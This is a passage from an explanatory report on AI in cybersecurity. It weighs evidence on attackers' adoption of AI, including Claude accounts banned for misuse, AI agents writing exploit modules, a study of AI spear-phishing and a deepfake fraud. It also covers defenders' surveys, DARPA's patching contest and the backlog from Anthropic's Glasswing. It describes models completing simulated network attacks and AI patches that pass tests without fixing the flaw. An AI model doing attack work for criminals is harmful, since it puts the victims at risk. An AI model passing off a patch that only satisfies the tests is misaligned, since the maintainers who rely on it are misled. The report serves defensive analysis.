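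Hutchins's best-known example is "breakout time", the security company CrowdStrike's measure of how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to a second system or to higher privileges. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike presented the figures alongside warnings about AI, but Hutchins pointed out that breakout time had been falling since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

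His graph begins in 2021, so only one year's fall came before ChatGPT. CrowdStrike's annual averages were 98 minutes in 2021, then 84, 62, 48 and 29 over the next four years. The yearly falls were 14, 22, 14 and 19 minutes, with no obvious change after ChatGPT's release. In percentage terms, though, the last fall was by far the largest, at about 40%. The figures neither show nor rule out that AI made attackers faster.

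Whatever the cause, 29 minutes is very little time for a defender. Hutchins noted that a company has to contain the attack in that time, not just notice it. If containment takes 30 minutes, it can be too late to stop an average human attacker, even if an AI system raises the alarm instantly.

Hutchins based his claim that most attackers have not adopted AI on more than a decade of studying their systems, but he did not count them. If adoption includes writing code with AI, the forum threads from 2026 suggest that his claim is too broad, at least for criminals who program. The claim is better supported for attackers who work inside a victim's network, since few of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude for that.

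Other evidence from 2026 makes Hutchins's description of AI-automated attacks as "extremely rare" harder to defend. *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) describes an attacker who used 12 AI agents to write and test 80 exploit modules within days. In a July announcement, Sophos (2026) said that criminals were building AI into their work. Two months after Hutchins wrote, Google judged that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". But these cases and judgements don't show what share of attackers use AI, so "most" could still be right.

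### What the records of break-ins contain

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is one of the largest collections of incidents, covering more than 31,000 from November 2024 to October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. It found that the median threat actor had used AI to help with 15 attack techniques, and that some had used it for 40 or 50. In the median case, 55 known pieces of malware already did what the attacker wanted from the AI. Fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with one known example or none.

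*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) explains that Verizon's AI figures describe 793 threat actors whom Anthropic had acted against for misusing Claude, not the breaches in Verizon's report. Anthropic confirms that it gave Verizon some results from its study of 832 accounts before publishing it, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Because everyone in the sample had used AI, Verizon's figures also cannot be used to estimate the share of breaches that involved it.

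The same report found that attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, making this the most common way in for the first time. The 31% includes every breach that began with a vulnerability, whether or not the attacker used AI, and the incidents ended before the newest models appeared. The figure has caused confusion because Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) placed it "in an AI world", and the headline on Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* credited AI with helping hackers in all of those breaches.

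The summary of *Threat Landscape 2025*, a report by the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, put AI-supported phishing at more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide. (Social engineering means tricking people instead of breaking into machines, and phishing is the kind that uses deceptive messages.) The body of the report, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*, claims only that "reportedly over 80%" of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". That figure excludes phone calls, text messages and other kinds of social engineering.

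The dates and the percentage match a March 2025 report by KnowBe4, a company that sells training and software against phishing. KnowBe4 wrote that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed "exhibited some use of AI". ENISA repeated the number without saying how it was established. An email carries no reliable sign of the tool used to write it, so an analyst usually has to guess from the style or from small variations between copies. "Some use" could also mean anything from correcting one sentence to generating a whole campaign.

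Even if measured accurately, the share of emails sent using AI can differ widely from the share of attackers who use it. Suppose one gang uses AI to send 80,000 emails while 20 others send 1,000 each without it. AI then accounts for 80% of the emails, but only one gang in 21 has adopted it.

### Why fraud suits AI

Even so, fraud is probably the clearest case of attackers adopting AI early. Most fraudsters need convincing words, and language models produce those cheaply in almost any language. A cloned voice or an invented photograph costs little more. Mistakes also matter little, because a fraudster who sends one person a clumsy message can try the next. And fraudsters don't have to break into anything if they can persuade the victim to send the money.

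The forum research fits this explanation. Fraud and other quick ways to make money were the main uses of AI in the threads that Hughes and colleagues read. Members said little about using deepfakes against companies, which the researchers thought more professional groups were probably doing elsewhere. Sophos had already found that Chinese-language gangs that combine fake romances with fake investments often used AI, especially for text and images.

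In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues describe a controlled experiment that tested AI's ability to deceive. They divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded who clicked a link in an email. Their AI tool looked up public information about each person and used it to write a personalized message.

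| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, not personalised (control group) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with a person's help | 56% |

The AI's phishing emails were more than four times as effective as the control emails, but much of the difference may come from personalisation, since the control emails were not personalised. The human experts are a fairer comparison, and the AI only equalled them. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 54% and 56% is less than one person.

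The AI's advantage was that it saved labour. A human expert has to research every target, which makes personalised emails too expensive to send to most people, whereas the tool could do this research for anyone. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large, based on an economic model rather than data on criminals' earnings.

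Deepfakes can work on people who would distrust an email. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call in which the officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee sent the thieves about HK$200 million (US$25 million). Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems.

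### From clicks to losses

A click is only the first step in a theft. The victim still has to type in a password or make a payment, the bank has to let the payment through, and the criminal has to move the money somewhere safe. Suppose a gang controls enough bank accounts to receive 20 stolen payments a week. If AI doubles the number of people willing to pay to 40, the gang earns no more until it finds more accounts. The money-laundering community on Dread mentioned AI only five times in eight years, which suggests that AI had done little to help criminals move stolen money.

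Phishing's share of recorded breaches also hasn't jumped along with the number of AI-written emails. According to jcmunera, attackers got in through phishing in 16% of the breaches in Verizon's report, the same share as a year earlier. The number of phishing breaches may still have risen if other kinds rose too. The figure also leaves out most scams in which the victim sends money.

The FBI's complaint records do include those scams. Sundriyal and colleagues cite its 2025 figures, which show more than 22,000 complaints of fraud involving AI and over $893 million in reported losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. Those losses equal roughly 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024, though the years differ.

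The true amount could be higher or lower than $893 million, since many victims never complain or never learn that AI was involved, while others may blame AI for a scam that didn't use it. A more basic problem is that the total includes all losses from frauds that involved AI, even those that might have happened without it. In the Arup case, the fake video call seems to have persuaded the employee, who had doubted the written message. For most of the other complaints, nobody knows whether the victim would have paid a scammer who didn't use AI.

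## What defenders have put into use and what slows them

Defenders' use of AI is easier to study than criminals' because researchers can survey defenders. But companies that sell AI defences pay for most of these surveys, and "using AI" can mean anything from owning a product with an AI feature to letting an agent disconnect a server.

### Buying AI, using it and letting it act

Darktrace, which sells AI defences, surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025 for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Of those surveyed, 77% said their organisation was using generative AI in the security products it runs, and 67% said it was using agentic AI.

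Darktrace also asked about the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" (a SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for attacks). Only 14% said that AI could act independently, including taking some steps to fix a problem. 70% said it could act with a person's approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Among chief information security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts. The analysts are more likely to be right because they work with the tools every day. Most respondents held leadership roles, so the 14% figure may be too high.

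In the latest survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 78% of 536 practitioners said they used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025 (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). Every respondent's employer was already adopting AI or planning to, so this is not the share of all organisations. The survey's sponsors include Microsoft and Google (SANS, *SEC536*).

SANS then asked, "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?" Of those using AI, 21% were experimenting and 33% had deployed it without depending on it. Another 27% had made it part of daily operations, 11% called it mission-critical and 7% called it fully autonomous. The last three groups make up 45% of users, or about 35% of everyone surveyed. A separate SANS survey of security operations centres, described in Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), gives a similar figure.

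SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates* describes a poll of 1,350 decision-makers, conducted for the security company Arctic Wolf, about what they look for in a product. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a survey by the company Kai that covered automatic fixes.

| Stage | Result | Survey |
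|---|---|---|
| Require AI features when choosing a supplier | 51% | Arctic Wolf |
| Have generative AI in their security products | 77% | Darktrace |
| Use AI tools in the security operations centre | 79% | SANS SOC |
| Have built those tools into a defined workflow | 36% | SANS SOC |
| Allow automated fixes without approval | 32% | Kai |
| Let AI act independently in the security operations centre | 14% | Darktrace |

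The last two figures differ partly because Kai asked about automation, which could include a simple script that updates web browsers overnight. The surveys also sampled different groups, so the table gives only a rough picture. Most organisations have some AI, perhaps a third use it routinely, and fewer let it act alone.

AI errors are one reason for keeping a person involved, which is consistent with Chismon's argument. In the SANS survey, 65% of practitioners said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. Only 25% tracked what share of real threats their AI caught, and 17% formally tracked its rate of false positives (alarms about harmless activity). Without these measurements, a team will find it hard to justify removing the approval step.

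Of the same practitioners, 95% believed that threat actors were using AI, and 78% said their organisations had seen AI-enabled attacks in the past year, although 33% only suspected it. Bromiley concluded that adversaries had adopted AI as fast as defenders, and sometimes faster. The survey is weak evidence for that comparison, because practitioners usually have to guess whether an attacker used AI.

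Defenders can also feel unprepared without being behind attackers. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 46% of respondents said they were not adequately prepared for AI-driven attacks, compared with 45% a year earlier and 60% in 2024. The share was 77% in Japan and 21% in Brazil. Brazil's defences are unlikely to be that much better, so some of the gap probably comes from how willing people are to admit weakness.

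### Microsoft's claims about both sides

Microsoft, which sells security products and sees a large share of the world's attacks, argues in its *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) that AI is speeding up both attackers and defenders. According to an employee's summary of the report, which Microsoft (2026) published in November, the median time between a flaw being discovered in the wild and an attacker weaponizing it was less than 24 hours. However, the summary adds that attacks run by AI were still few and that people still directed most complex intrusions.

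The claims about defenders are less specific. Microsoft says AI "can strengthen defense" by speeding up discovery, analysis, prioritisation and response. Although it sells AI defences, it also expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before falling.

According to the report, Microsoft processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day, blocks 4.7 million new malware files a day and employs the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers. These figures show how much Microsoft can observe, but don't measure how much AI helps. A better test would compare break-ins at similar customers with and without AI. The 2025 edition also claims that Microsoft blocked $4 billion of fraud in a year, but some of those frauds would have failed anyway.

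Outside evidence mostly supports what Microsoft says about attackers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added more than 110 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. This supports Microsoft's claim about attackers' speed, though the catalogue doesn't show whether they used AI. Microsoft also reported that two models had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders, and the UK's AI Security Institute independently got a similar result. Both tests measured attack capability, so they provide little evidence about how well AI defends a network.

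Critics such as Hutchins accuse vendors of exaggerating AI attacks to sell products. Microsoft's best reply is that much of its report doesn't help it do that. The report says AI-run attacks are rare and that AI makes existing kinds of attack easier without creating a new kind. Much of its advice is about stronger logins and tighter limits on access, which don't require an AI product. Microsoft can also point to the flaws it has fixed, which outsiders can count.

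### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. Each task cost about $152 on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them.

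These results are good evidence of what the systems can do. But the percentages combine all seven teams, so any single system didn't necessarily find 86% of the flaws. The organisers also chose the programs, prepared them for automated testing and scored the results. A bad patch lost a team points, whereas in ordinary use it could stop a hospital's booking system. DARPA arranged for the teams to release their systems as open-source software and offered another $1.4 million for putting the technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on. These steps make the systems easier to adopt, but they don't show that anybody uses them regularly.

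A later test suggests a reason to be cautious about AI-written patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex real flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, and others subtly changed the program's behavior.

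The study's six difficult flaws don't represent everyday repairs, and newer models may do better. Still, the study shows that Chismon's point about unclear signals applies to writing patches as well as installing them, because a patch can pass a test without fixing the flaw. Finding a flaw can give a clearer signal, since a crash can prove that the flaw exists.

### Project Glasswing and early access

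Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected defenders search for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 partners had access at first, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations.

Restricting a model in this way gives the chosen defenders a lead until attackers can get one as good. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about seven months behind closed models at orchestrating attacks. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, the lead would have ended around November 2026. The lead could be longer if open-weight models are further behind at finding new flaws, or shorter if attackers steal access to an account that can use the model. In that time, these defenders still have to write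 patches for the flaws they find, and their customers have to install them.

Organisations outside the project can therefore benefit too. A hospital that uses a partner's software is safer once the partner releases a patch and the hospital installs it, but it gets no such help with a records system that a local contractor wrote. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco were already among the most advanced defenders, so early access can widen the divide that the NCSC predicted even as it makes widely used software safer.

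Anthropic has since widened access. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme to create three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). It also gave 11 companies that protect industrial systems access to Claude (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). A small organisation with no security staff would still struggle to act on the results.

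### From discovery to an installed patch

Before work on a patch can start, someone has to check that a reported flaw is real and tell the software's maintainers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) broke down its count.

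| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Total that Anthropic says it has found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Remaining after duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Only about 0.6% of the findings were marked fixed, which VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity said looked like "a staggering failure", but most of the others had never reached a maintainer. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's own dashboard, which listed 5,087 flaws as reported. The dashboard counted 629 of these (12%) as patched, including those whose maintainers had not replied to Anthropic, which left nearly 4,500 without a patch. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products.

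Checking the findings takes a lot of time. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws. The new service sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, so they get the information sooner but must check it themselves.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November, he had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six that were, all of low severity. Nine more were under assessment. VulnCheck argues that this casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, though that rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, and it counts duplicates as genuine. Experts have also searched curl's code for years, so false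 reports may be more common there than in neglected software.

Anthropic says the reports maintainers get from AI have generally improved. On a test of finding known vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Garrity also accepts that AI is effective at finding flaws, but he calls Anthropic's launch claims hype because the repairs that followed fell short of them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it too has a commercial interest in the argument.

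Defenders who control the software and have enough staff can move faster. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though an "issue" may be much less serious than an exploitable flaw. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). It had fixed 164 in April and 130 in May (CrowdStrike, *May 2026 Patch Tuesday*, 2026). The total for the whole previous year was 1,273 (Sivesind, *2026 Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report*, 2026). Microsoft's increase is some of the best evidence that a large software maker is using AI to get much more defensive work done.

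Microsoft combines many fixes in each update, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate patches, but they still have to test and install the updates. Campus Technology reports that 60% of organisations in Kai's survey took more than seven days to fix a critical vulnerability. Moody's found in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If attackers can build an exploit within a day, as Microsoft reports, these organisations are in much the same position as the slow installer in the worked example.

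From January 2027, Anthropic will also give software makers less time to fix flaws before it discloses them, with 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws and 45 days for others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It is shortening the deadlines because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). This should speed up some repairs, but if a volunteer can't finish a patch in 30 days, attackers may learn about the flaw before users have a fix.

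### More recorded flaws, and more exploited ones

Public records also show that vulnerability discovery has sped up. Microsoft counted nearly 40,000 entries added to the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and estimated 72,000 for the full year. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by 9 November. If the two counts are comparable, the average monthly rate since June has been almost double that of the first half.

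Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by the middle of the month, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400. Defenders also have to pick those flaws out of a much longer list.

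Many of the extra flaws discovered were there before anybody recorded them, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become worse. The figures also don't show that attackers used AI to exploit these flaws. But if AI were mostly finding obscure flaws that attackers ignored, we would expect the share of flaws exploited to have fallen.

Attackers have exploited two (0.45%) of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. At the general rate of exploitation, we would expect about six, so the difference is small. Garrity takes the low number as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had suggested. That could be true, but we would also see a low number if defenders had found dangerous flaws first and patched them in time.

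### The UK's Cyber Shield

The UK government wants to automate more of this work across the country through Cyber Shield. The NCSC first mentioned the plan in April 2026, and in May the head of GCHQ, its parent agency, said a blueprint existed. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes a plan in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would detect and contain attacks, sometimes without a person stepping in. The agents would share what they learned across organisations and could block a malicious website for the whole country.

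For this to work, the agents would have to make safe changes to live systems with many owners, and those owners would have to trust the agents. The NCSC plans to test the technology with government and critical sectors first, and admits it faces "significant delivery challenges". Security specialists pointed to old systems, slow patching and the cost for public bodies. One asked what would happen to the findings of a national vulnerability scanner, a reasonable question given Glasswing's backlog. Another said organisations often get breached through weak passwords and poor configuration, which advanced agents would not necessarily fix.

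In September, Martin reported that the NCSC was still preparing to publish a research agenda on how to make autonomous defence safe enough to use. Private companies have moved faster, with a more cautious design. In November, Microsoft made its Perception product generally available. It has its own red and blue agents, as well as "green" agents that make repairs. According to Darktrace, a Microsoft partner, security teams set the agents' limits and approve high-impact actions.
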